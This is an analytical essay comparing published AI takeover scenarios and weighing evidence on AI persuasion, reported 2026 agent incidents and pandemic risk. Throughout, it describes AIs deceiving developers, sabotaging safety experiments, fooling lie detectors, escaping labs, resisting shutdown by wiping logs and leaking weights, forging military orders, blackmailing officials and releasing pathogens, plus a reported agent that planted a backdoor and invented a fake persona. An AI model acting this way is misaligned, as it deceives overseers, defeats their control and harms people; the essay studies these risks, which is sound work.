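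*AI 2027* is an example of the simpler story these readers have in mind, in which officials hand power to Agent-5 and nobody has to fall ill first. If people would behave that way, a pandemic only adds risk for the AI. It could expose Sable or kill the people who keep its computers running.

 

Still, the virus has a purpose, because Sable wants more than a handover. It also fears the military laboratories it can't reach, and a gradual handover would give them time to build a rival. The virus makes more sense if Sable is in a hurry to prevent that.

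In a review that Mowshowitz quotes, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the story strings together unlikely events, in which AIs build biological weapons, everyone gives in to blackmail and the authorities notice nothing. He considers the whole series very improbable. Mowshowitz replies that the AI doesn't need every step to succeed, because it tries many things at once and keeps backup plans, and that the story doesn't assume that nobody suspects anything.

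The reply works well for the early part of the plot. Sable could have got its first computers through theft or fraud, for instance, if blackmail had failed. The reply works less well for the virus. Sable releases only one, which has to spread everywhere, kill slowly enough to keep the economy going, resist every treatment except Sable-mini's, and be impossible to trace to Sable. The authors could say that Sable would have tried something else if the virus had failed, but a failed attempt might have alerted the whole world.

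### Does the story need a sudden leap?

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that the book assumes fast takeoff without defending it. Fast takeoff is the idea that AI will go rapidly from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks. Collier says it plays a major role in chapters 7 to 9, yet the book barely explains it. She thinks this matters because gradual progress would give people more than one chance to get things right. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

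Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the authors chose an AI that can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control. They wanted to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He also quotes them saying they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one.

Harms is right that Sable takes over first and has its intelligence explosion afterwards. But Collier's objection still has some force against chapter 7, where Sable becomes dangerous in a single night and Galvanic has no chance to study a slightly weaker version that tried the same thing and failed. The pandemic also depends on Sable being far ahead of everyone else in biology. A world with thousands of comparable AIs might end just as badly, but this plan would be much harder to carry out there, because Sable-mini would no longer be the only source of cures.

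### The video version

In 2026 AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, released a video retelling the story. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the team had to fit the plot and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes and wanted Sable to resemble current AI systems more closely. The video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. It lacks the long-term memory of the book's Sable and can't think as one mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. The team wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and they say they weren't criticising the book's realism.

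That partly answers the suspicion that the plot relies on made-up abilities, but it isn't evidence that real events would follow the story.

The video also simplifies the pandemic, which has several waves in the book. A commenter on AI in Context's announcement of the video couldn't see how Sable had stopped its competitors, or why the virus stopped at 10%. They wondered whether Sable had spread the virus to gain power from the response and crowd out everyone else. That is roughly what happens in the book, and the deaths don't stop at 10%. The cancers return, and people keep relying on Sable-mini until Sable has no more use for them.

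## Do other short-timeline stories follow the same order?

Mostly they don't. In Clymer's story, the AI releases its pathogens early and bargains with governments afterwards. In a 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, two AIs prepare pathogens and threaten to use them, but never do. Some other accounts of the next few years contain no AI-made pathogen. The order seems to depend mainly on how long the AI can wait and whether it has anyone to bargain with.

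### U3 runs out of patience

U3 belongs to OpenEye, a fictional American company. OpenEye trains it on thousands of programming and maths problems, reinforcing the reasoning that led to right answers, and it starts to think in strings of numbers that researchers mostly can't read. Researchers catch it faking results to raise its scores. After several months they seem to have fixed this, though some worry that U3 has only learned to behave while it is being watched. When they question U3, it gives a touching speech about its love for humanity and apple pie, and their lie detectors don't go off. Because OpenEye's closest American rivals are four months behind and a Chinese company is seven months behind, nobody spends long on the worry.

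Up to this point U3 behaves much like Agent-4. In March 2026 it stops relying on people's goodwill and breaks into OpenEye's systems. It then manipulates the results of the company's safety experiments, so that good methods of reading its mind look worthless and bad ones look promising. It lets an Israeli informant inside the company take a copy of it, and within months it is also running in Chinese and Russian data centres. From Russia it gets onto the open internet, where it earns money through remote jobs, financial trades and scams.

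At this stage Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government, but U3 can't do that quickly because America and China have agreed not to deploy dramatically superhuman AI, except in the military and some small research projects. The public gets a deliberately slowed assistant called Nova. In August 2026, people still outnumber humanoid robots by a million to one.

Clymer gives two reasons why U3 won't wait for this to change. First, human decisions are slow. Officials have to understand their situation, write memos about it and repeat this at every level of a bureaucracy, while U3 works at up to a thousand times the speed of a human expert. Second, rival AIs are becoming more capable and more numerous every day. Some are loyal to their makers, and one, Claudius, openly accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the accusation because companies that lag behind OpenEye have an obvious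 motive to call it reckless. U3 secretly replaces some of its rivals with imitations that share its goals, but others are too well defended to attack.

U3 turns to violence more because of its rivals than because of the bureaucracy. Like U3, Agent-5 thinks far faster than people do, but it is content to wait for years because it has a deal with the only other AI that could threaten it. U3 has no such deal and never tries to get one. It chooses a route "more violent than it would have liked" because it expects to lose its lead otherwise.

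### Killing first, bargaining afterwards

U3 has hardly any physical power, so it plans to destroy everyone else's and then rebuild faster than its competitors can. It sets up biotech companies with real employees and boards, and a chief executive who exists only on video calls. The young people who staff the laboratories take instructions through earbuds and think they have joined an exciting startup that is looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. They are making several pathogens, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. This takes deception, but not a very sophisticated kind, because U3 doesn't have to persuade the staff to do anything they know is terrible.

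The pathogens wouldn't reach submarine crews, or pilots who got to a shelter in time, and those forces could bomb U3's hidden bases. So U3 first gets America and China to use up their weapons on each other. It feeds each government forged intelligence that the other is about to attack, and blackmails some Chinese aides into helping. In July 2026 it calls an American warship, imitating a commander's voice, gives the correct authentication codes and orders a strike on a Chinese base.

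The forged order starts the war, which surprises the President as much as anyone. But he doesn't want to admit a mistake to voters, and he tells members of Congress that this is a chance to set China back in a war that was probably coming anyway. They authorise military force, and within two weeks both countries have used most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had also hoped for a nuclear war, but national security officials find the origins of the conflict suspicious and the fighting doesn't escalate that far.

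Two weeks into the war, hundreds of people in 30 major cities fall ill. (Clymer dates this to June 2026 but has the war begin a month later, so one of the dates must be wrong.) America and China sign an emergency treaty, and most countries go into lockdown, but the pathogens keep spreading and crops rot in the fields.

U3 does most of its bargaining only at this point. It has already vaccinated some criminal groups and cult leaders that it chose because they were easy to manipulate, and it invites them to join it and "build a better world". The recruits work in its bases under constant surveillance, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears. When a fifth of the world's population is dead, U3 contacts heads of state in their shelters and offers vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts. America and China ignore the offer, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities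 and use their remaining conventional weapons against U3's bases, many of which turn out to be decoys. By January 2027 about 3% of humanity is alive.

Consensus-1 uses its pathogens when it already controls everything, whereas U3 uses them to gain control. U3's offer to the heads of state persuades them only because of what U3 has done to them, so it is better described as extortion. U3 does try a little ordinary persuasion at the end, when its soldiers tell the survivors that other AIs would have done the same, and with colder goals.

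U3 also still depends heavily on human labour when it attacks. People run its production lines, and robots don't outnumber its human labourers until 2031. A reader commenting on Clymer's story objects that 3% of humanity couldn't maintain the industry an AI needs. That is about 240 million people at today's population, which would be plenty if they were healthy and in the right places, but most are starving and scattered. U3 has stocked its bases with batteries, computers and machine tools, so it could keep running for a while. It's much less clear whether it could keep making advanced chips, and Clymer says only that industry recovers quickly.

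Once it has enough robots, U3 could kill all the survivors. Instead, it keeps them in glass domes with gardens and robot servants, because it still has "a grain of morality" and looking after them takes very few of its resources. Consensus-1 could have done the same with similarly few resources, but it is written with different values. The survivors' actions don't affect which of these endings they get.

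### Writing a planner smarter than yourself

Just after U3 spreads around the world and before it makes any pathogens, Clymer complains that he has to invent a war plan. He compares U3 to a chess grandmaster who is already a queen up. Saying only that it wins somehow would be a "superintelligence of the gaps", he writes, like a Greek play in which a god turns up to settle the plot. So he describes a plan anyway, and asks readers who think the experiments would take too long or governments would respond differently to remember how much more capable a nation of AIs would be than a blogger on a Sunday afternoon.

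That is a reasonable thing to ask about the laboratory work, where U3 might well find a better method than Clymer could. It is less reasonable to ask about the governments, because the President's decision to go along with an accidental war and the officials' refusal to listen to Claudius are claims about how people behave. If Clymer is wrong about people, U3's greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make the plot plausible.

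The aside also suggests that if U3 is already far ahead by March 2026, critics should focus on the earlier events, in which a company fails to notice that its AI is deceiving it. These events are closer to the author's own work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast episode with a reading of the story, says he works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AIs that may not be trustworthy. Someone who doubts the mould and the naval battle can still learn from the part about the lie detectors.

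### Pathogens as a threat

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) revises the same group's *AI 2027* story. Its main author, who signs as Steven, made two main changes. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down. Smaller changes include slightly easier alignment, a somewhat more competent American government, and AIs that rely more on persuasion and manipulation.

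The competition leads companies to rush their AIs to market. One AI, while updating a hospital's medication system, knowingly removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The public anger unexpectedly helps by making the government more willing to act when a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks. One of the rival companies also has a mostly aligned AI, Elara-3.

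The President orders the two AIs to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The scientists who read the results find them ambiguous, but the White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders a shutdown. Agent-4 loses even though it is a better manipulator here than in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where a committee with similar doubts votes to carry on.

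Agent-4 has a second plan. It helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy forms an alliance with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. After China shuts it down too, Agent-4 leaks its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It says they don't need to trust it completely, but should trust America even less. It adds that they can watch everything it does and shut it down whenever they like, and that countries that reject its offer will fall behind those that accept.

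Of all the stories, this one has the clearest example of persuasion by argument. The letter appeals to fears the leaders already have, and some of it is true, since America does have far more computing power than they do. America counters by offering a share of its AI computing power to any government that lets inspectors search its data centres for Agent-4. Its closest allies accept, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin to use Agent-4.

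Agent-4 also gives them reasons to use it less cautiously. It helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals, and then it helps the police catch them. Sable does something similar on a much larger scale with its virus, creating a problem that people need its help to solve.

By late November 2027 many countries have put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and missiles, and it has hidden access to the military software of other countries. A few terrorist groups have begun making viruses for it. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight one another. Waiting won't improve their odds, because America's computing power will soon make Elara-3 far more capable than they are.

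U3 was in much the same position when it released its pathogens. Agent-4 and Deep-2 instead try to provoke a larger war. An Iranian drone swarm hits one of Elara-3's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might respond to further AI progress with nuclear weapons. Elara-3 persuades the American government not to test these threats, arguing that the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as people do. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but doesn't escalate further.

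The AIs then propose a settlement that divides the universe. They prefer this to using their weapons, which include biological ones, but will use them if they have to. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Humans keep the Earth. A new AI called Consensus-1 enforces the deal, which most governments know only as an arms control treaty. Humanity survives and eventually settles other planets, but it permanently loses access to three-quarters of space.

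In this story the pathogens are useful to the AIs only as long as they don't release them. For the threat to work, someone on the other side has to understand it and be able to make a promise the AIs can rely on. Elara-3 can do both, and the White House listens to it. Clymer's story also has aligned AIs that tell the truth about the dangerous one, but officials assume they are speaking for a competitor. If the officials had believed Claudius, U3 would have been in a position more like Agent-4's.

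The ending gives little reason for comfort. Steven says it is hard to predict whether such a deal would hold or collapse into world war, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. In comments published alongside the story, Kokotajlo says the events are a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but adds that things like this happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also admits that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

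### A call to the President

*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023) is a shorter story in which an AI threatens the government but has no pathogen. It takes the form of a briefing at a new federal institute in early January 2025. Mukobi published it in December 2023, more than a year before any of the others, and expected most of his guesses to be wrong.

An adviser explains that an AI calling itself ALICE escaped from Google DeepMind over a weekend in December by manipulating employees and exploiting software flaws. Since then, people have lost millions of dollars to scams. Others have received threats ordering them to deliver raw materials to unknown recipients, and something has attacked public infrastructure. Some people have joined cults devoted to a "digital god", which persuades them to do seemingly random things.

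ALICE escapes the laboratory through manipulation and gains followers through persuasion, but it seems to get most of its money and materials through fraud and threats. The adviser thinks it still needs more computing power, more wealth and perhaps parts for drones and robots, and so may want to trade. The White House then calls to say that ALICE has phoned the President with demands.

The story stops there, at about the point where Clymer had to start inventing a war plan. We don't learn what ALICE wants or what it will do if the President refuses. One reader responded that a superintelligent AI would keep cooperating until it could strike with overwhelming force, and suggested a biological weapon that would put people under its control. Mukobi's story has no pathogen, but one was among the first things this reader thought of, perhaps because the idea was already familiar.

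### AI everywhere, and no takeover

A short-timeline story doesn't have to include either half of the pattern. Rudolf Laine, who writes online as L Rudolf L, published a long year-by-year forecast called *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025). In it, AI does most software work by 2027 and superhuman AIs do much of the AI research in 2028, but no misaligned AI takes over in the 2020s. Scene Wiki's *L Rudolf L*, part of an unofficial index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a one-line description of the forecast as an "Extremely slow takeoff" that assumes alignment will be solved.

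Laine is unusually sceptical about persuasion. In his forecast, AIs match humans at persuasion in controlled text chats by 2025, but this hardly matters. Most real persuasion depends on building relationships with the right people over a long time, and AIs are bad at long-term plans. They also lack the talent a few people have for coming up with ideas that spread. The internet as a whole already selects for catchy ideas better than any individual can, so an AI that beats any one person at this wouldn't necessarily be able to steer society.

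Agent-5 would pass the first two of these tests, since AI 2027 makes it good at long-term planning and gives it months to befriend officials. The point about the internet casts doubt on whether an AI could steer public opinion, but it applies less to a few hundred officials who use the same adviser every day.

Persuasion becomes more important in Laine's forecast by 2029, when AIs can supply superhuman charisma on demand. Hundreds of thousands of small cults appear, and one in America has a few million members. People trust the AIs because they are almost always right and helpful, which is also why officials trust Agent-5. But humans run these cults, and the AI's persuasion gives them power over other people while the AI gains nothing. The typical founder creates an attractive AI prophet, poses as its assistant and collects the money, status and sex.

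The biological threat in this story also comes from humans, and it remains a background risk, whereas in *AI 2027* a biological weapon completes the plot. By 2027, AI models could meaningfully help someone engineer a pandemic. None occurs because there are some safeguards, though patchy, laboratory work is difficult, and by luck no motivated terrorist tries. By 2030 the danger is greater, because models without safeguards are circulating freely and there is no quick way to protect the world.

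In Laine's story, a rogue AI doesn't attempt a takeover because it would enter a world already full of capable AIs and the people using them. A few AIs earn enough to pay for their own servers, but they struggle because humans with AIs of their own try to take their customers. Competition in cybersecurity is equally fierce. A commenter objected that a smarter AI could still make plenty of money, and that an AI's ability to defeat the world doesn't depend much on hacking. The second objection is a good one if Clymer's story and the Sable story are right, because in both the AI needs hacking and money mainly to get access to a laboratory.

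The forecast's larger assumption about alignment is that by 2027 researchers know how to train a model to let them change its goals. Another comment points out that a model might recognise the tests for this and pass them without having changed. If so, Laine's AIs could be as misaligned as Agent-4 and waiting to act. He doesn't claim to have excluded this, and he writes that by the end of 2027 nothing has ruled out a more sudden takeoff.

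His story has no villain, but its closing pages are still gloomy. China's rulers promise that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, a promise that would be needed only if people were no longer useful. Humans still give orders and the AIs still obey, but what happens depends less on those orders combined than on "what propagates fastest".

### Losing control without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops a similar worry into a general argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers. As AIs take over more of this work, institutions lose that reason to look after people. People could try to regain influence by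 voting or spending, but both would become less effective as their share of income and their importance to the state declined.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no AI has to plan a takeover or fool anyone. A company adopts AI to cut costs, its competitors follow to stay in business, and governments do the same. Humans could still permanently lose control, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction. People may notice what is happening and pass laws against it while they still can, but any country that acts alone may fall behind the others.

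Much of this happens in *AI 2027* too, where competition sidelines the officials who refuse to use Agent-5 and hardly anyone's work is needed by 2029. Even if Consensus-1 had no secret aims and never released a pathogen, people in the race ending would still have lost most of their power. The pathogen turns this loss of control into extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think the loss of control could happen without a hostile AI.

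### The stories side by side

These seven accounts are only a sample of the published scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper, presents five more, including some in which AI capabilities plateau. The seven are also far from independent, since the AI Futures Project produced two of them and its members helped inspire Clymer's. In four of the seven, a misaligned AI has an engineered pathogen made, and in three it releases one. Those proportions reflect what a fairly small group of writers finds plausible or dramatic, so we can't infer a probability from them.

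| Story | What persuasion obtains | Physically independent at release? | What the weapon does | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Wide deployment, the reliance of governments, a robot economy and control of the armed forces | Yes | Clears away people after the takeover | No ordinary humans, only stored brain scans and engineered human-like creatures |
| The Sable story | Helpers and some access to laboratories, alongside bribery and fraud | No | Makes people depend on Sable-mini and accept automation | Nobody in the end, though the virus doesn't finish the killing |
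| Clymer | The developer's trust and unwitting laboratory staff; forged orders and blackmail start the war | No | Destroys states and forces survivors to bargain | About 3% of humanity in January 2027; U3 later keeps survivors in domes |
| AI Futures Project | A home in more than a dozen countries and control of many of their weapons | No release, and not independent | Serves as a threat in negotiations | Humanity, with a quarter of space |
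| Mukobi | Escape from the laboratory and a following; fraud and threats bring money and materials | No release, and not independent | No pathogen in the story | Humanity is alive when the story stops |
| Laine | Followers for cults that humans run | No release by an AI | A pandemic is a risk from human terrorists | Humanity, with declining influence |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Very little, because competition drives adoption | No release | No weapon in the argument | People lose control and may or may not survive |

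## Can AI persuasion do what the middle of these stories requires?

The AIs in these stories use persuasion in three ways. They change strangers' views, as Sable does through its social media accounts. They get particular people to do things that take effort or carry a risk, such as working in U3's laboratories. And they keep the trust of officials and executives for months or years, as Agent-5 and Consensus-1 do. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change strangers' minds, and some evidence that it can get people to act when the effort and risk are small. Nobody has run an experiment that comes close to testing whether AI could deceive a government for years.

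### Changing strangers' minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive of the standard models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people nearly 12 points further than the control group moved. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people about 16 points, or 26 points among those who disagreed at the start.

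The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and apparent facts. Giving a model personal information about the user never added more than a point. This counts slightly against the Sable story, which includes a file on every person on Earth. But the finding only covers political arguments, and such a file would probably be more useful for bribery or blackmail.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power than the largest of 2025 would be only about three points more persuasive. The gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training was larger. With some extra training, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as one of those versions. We can't extrapolate from these results to a superintelligence with much confidence,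 but they don't suggest that persuasiveness rises sharply as models grow, or that only the leading AI would have it.

These experiments compared AI with no persuasion, so they couldn't show whether AI was more persuasive than a talented human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

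Ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, the debaters 8.3 points more and the AI models about 13. Among people who initially opposed the view, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Most of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the AI was still about four points ahead.

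None of the 275 people in the debater and public groups did better than the AI's average. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring superpersuasion, but the result depends on how much the AI writes and how fast. The AI sent almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. People were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

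The results also bear on Scott Alexander's argument that talents as rare as Bill Clinton's suggest superpersuasion is possible. Hardly any persuader stood out in these conversations, and none of the world champions showed a talent like Clinton's. Two persuaders from the same group typically differed by around a point. Charisma may matter little in typed policy arguments with a stranger, but the AI won without it, by supplying more material than the other person could examine. Agent-5 has the same advantage over officials, since it writes briefings far faster than their staff could check them.

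### How long it lasts

The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had argued about policy with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

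Two points after ten months isn't much for a story about an AI that holds a government's trust for years. But all of that came from a single conversation about an issue, usually about 15 minutes long, whereas officials in *AI 2027* talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or build on it.

The participants were also paid. Outside an experiment, most people won't spend 15 minutes debating immigration policy with a chatbot, and both teams think this may limit AI persuasion more than any lack of skill. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI trying to persuade the general public, but not for Agent-5, because the people it most needs to influence are eager to use it.

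### Getting people to act

People can change their rating on a 0-to-100 opinion scale without committing to anything. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website, entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails. After about seven minutes with an AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

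The instructions and models that were best at changing opinions were no better than the rest at getting people to sign petitions. Packing the conversation with facts was the best method for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still worked. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, but won signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause and hadn't yet acted.

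The last of the experiments with expert persuaders, which measured donations, gave a similar result. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

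Signing a petition or giving up 21p is very different from smuggling a copy of an AI out of a laboratory, but some of the acts in the stories are more like signing a petition than they look. The young people in U3's laboratories think they are curing Alzheimer's disease, so U3 only has to get them to act on something they already believe in, and the experiments suggest that AI is quite good at that. The experiments didn't test whether AI can persuade people to do what they think is wrong or dangerous. U3 and Sable usually turn to bribery, blackmail or forgery for that.

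### An agent with two names

In July 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own) tried to deceive people outside an experiment without being asked to. The experiment was a hacking exercise on simulated networks, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and employs several of the persuasion researchers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs, and AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

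In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a free program on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It looked up the people who maintained the program and invented identities to pressure one of them.

Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* tells the story from the student's side. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then posed as "Lena Brandt", an engineer in Germany, who agreed with its first identity and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

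The deception failed, and AISI has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions. AISI reviewed the records of all 122 runs, so it would probably have found a successful deception. Without such a review, it would be hard to learn much from a reported failure, because successful deceptions go unreported. AISI also warns that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on someone being alert.

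The evidence is still limited. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how often agents would behave like this in other conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the exercise legitimately, although agents also broke the rules in runs without the mistake.

Demir could inspect the code and consult another AI that had no part in the scheme, a small example of the defensive AI that Vitalik Buterin hopes for. Agent-5's overseers in *AI 2027* can no longer make either kind of check. The agent in the AISI exercise also had to keep up its story for only a short time, since the whole attempt took 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

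### Holding trust for years

A real test of what Agent-5 does would need an AI adviser that powerful people used every day for months, in decisions where a mistake could ruin them. The AI would have to work against them secretly while their rivals tried to expose it. The persuasion experiments differ in nearly every respect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. This could hinder Agent-5 at first, when it would have to compete with an official's old friends and staff. But after a year of good advice it would have an established relationship of its own, which could give it an advantage over any newcomer who warned against it.

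Without an experiment, the best evidence is how companies have treated models that misbehaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. The pause covered models intended for release, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

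Then, on 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to release in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks during tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

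So these systems did lose trust when they visibly misbehaved. OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra more severely than the committee in *AI 2027* treats Agent-4, which stays in use after much more alarming evidence. Superhuman persuasion did not save the model, and this is evidence against the view that companies would ignore every warning sign.

But training resumed on 1 October, after only 11 days. OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training because it considers this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research and monitoring, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying customers. OpenAI puts this model in its highest risk category for hacking and says it is more likely than its predecessor to stay within its assigned task, according to Help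 Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after it scrapped the previous version.

OpenAI spent the pause looking for weaknesses and repairing them, so its quick return wasn't necessarily reckless. But it fits the part of *AI 2027* in which people want to carry on and competition gives them a reason to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a "heated battle" for business customers, with OpenAI raising money and Anthropic days away from selling shares to the public. Those pressures would exist whether or not any model argued for its own release.

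All of this concerns misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Agent-4's sabotage is discovered too, but Agent-5 stays trusted because nobody finds anything wrong with it, and we can't learn from discovered incidents how often misbehaviour goes unnoticed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They reported only that agents could have done this, not that any had. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found by going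 back over old records. Some misbehaviour had therefore gone unnoticed for a while, though the agents probably hadn't planned to hide it.

### Where lobbying and fraud are enough

Much of the middle of these stories takes no more persuasive skill than a competent lobbyist or swindler has. Wide deployment is the easiest step, because companies want to sell their models and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. In the 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 writes to governments that already distrust America and invites them to act on that distrust. This is ordinary diplomacy, and it resembles what AI did best in the petition experiments. The scams that bring in money for Sable and U3 are ordinary crime. U3's sham biotech companies are a bigger fraud than any AI has been seen to carry out, but people have kept sham companies going for years.

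Agent-5 persuades the American military to take humans out of the loop, which goes well beyond any persuasion that anyone has measured. The commanders could lose a war if they are wrong, so we can't infer whether they would agree from an experiment with petitions and £1 bonuses. American intelligence agencies would presumably also want to check what Agent-5 said about China's new weapons.

The part that goes furthest beyond the evidence is the year and more in which Agent-5 hides its real aims from people whose job is to look for them. *AI 2027* claims that a typical lobbyist's charisma would be enough, which is easier to believe after these experiments, because charisma hardly seemed to matter in them. Faking the evidence about itself is much harder. A student who was trying to improve his CV caught the agent that invented Lena Brandt, whereas Agent-5 has to avoid being caught even once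 for as long as humans could still shut it down.

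## Could an engineered pathogen kill everyone?

An engineered pathogen could plausibly kill a large share of humanity, but nobody has shown that one could kill everyone. Experts disagree about how deadly a fast-spreading disease can be. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that an AI would also have to kill the survivors by other means. The outcome depends heavily on the world's defences at the time, which are barely covered in the stories.

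### Why writers choose pathogens

A contagious disease spreads by itself, so an AI with few robots or helpers could still do enormous harm with one. In the interview *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, contrasts pandemic viruses with older biological weapons such as anthrax, which harm only the people an attacker reaches directly. He estimates that an attack with the older weapons might kill 100,000 people if everything went right for the attacker, far too few for a takeover story.

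An AI can also prepare a pathogen in secret. Many laboratories develop medicines, and an outsider can't easily tell what one of them is working on. U3 hides its weapons this way in Clymer's story. Robot armies are harder to hide, although Agent-5 doesn't need to hide them because it gets governments to ask for them.

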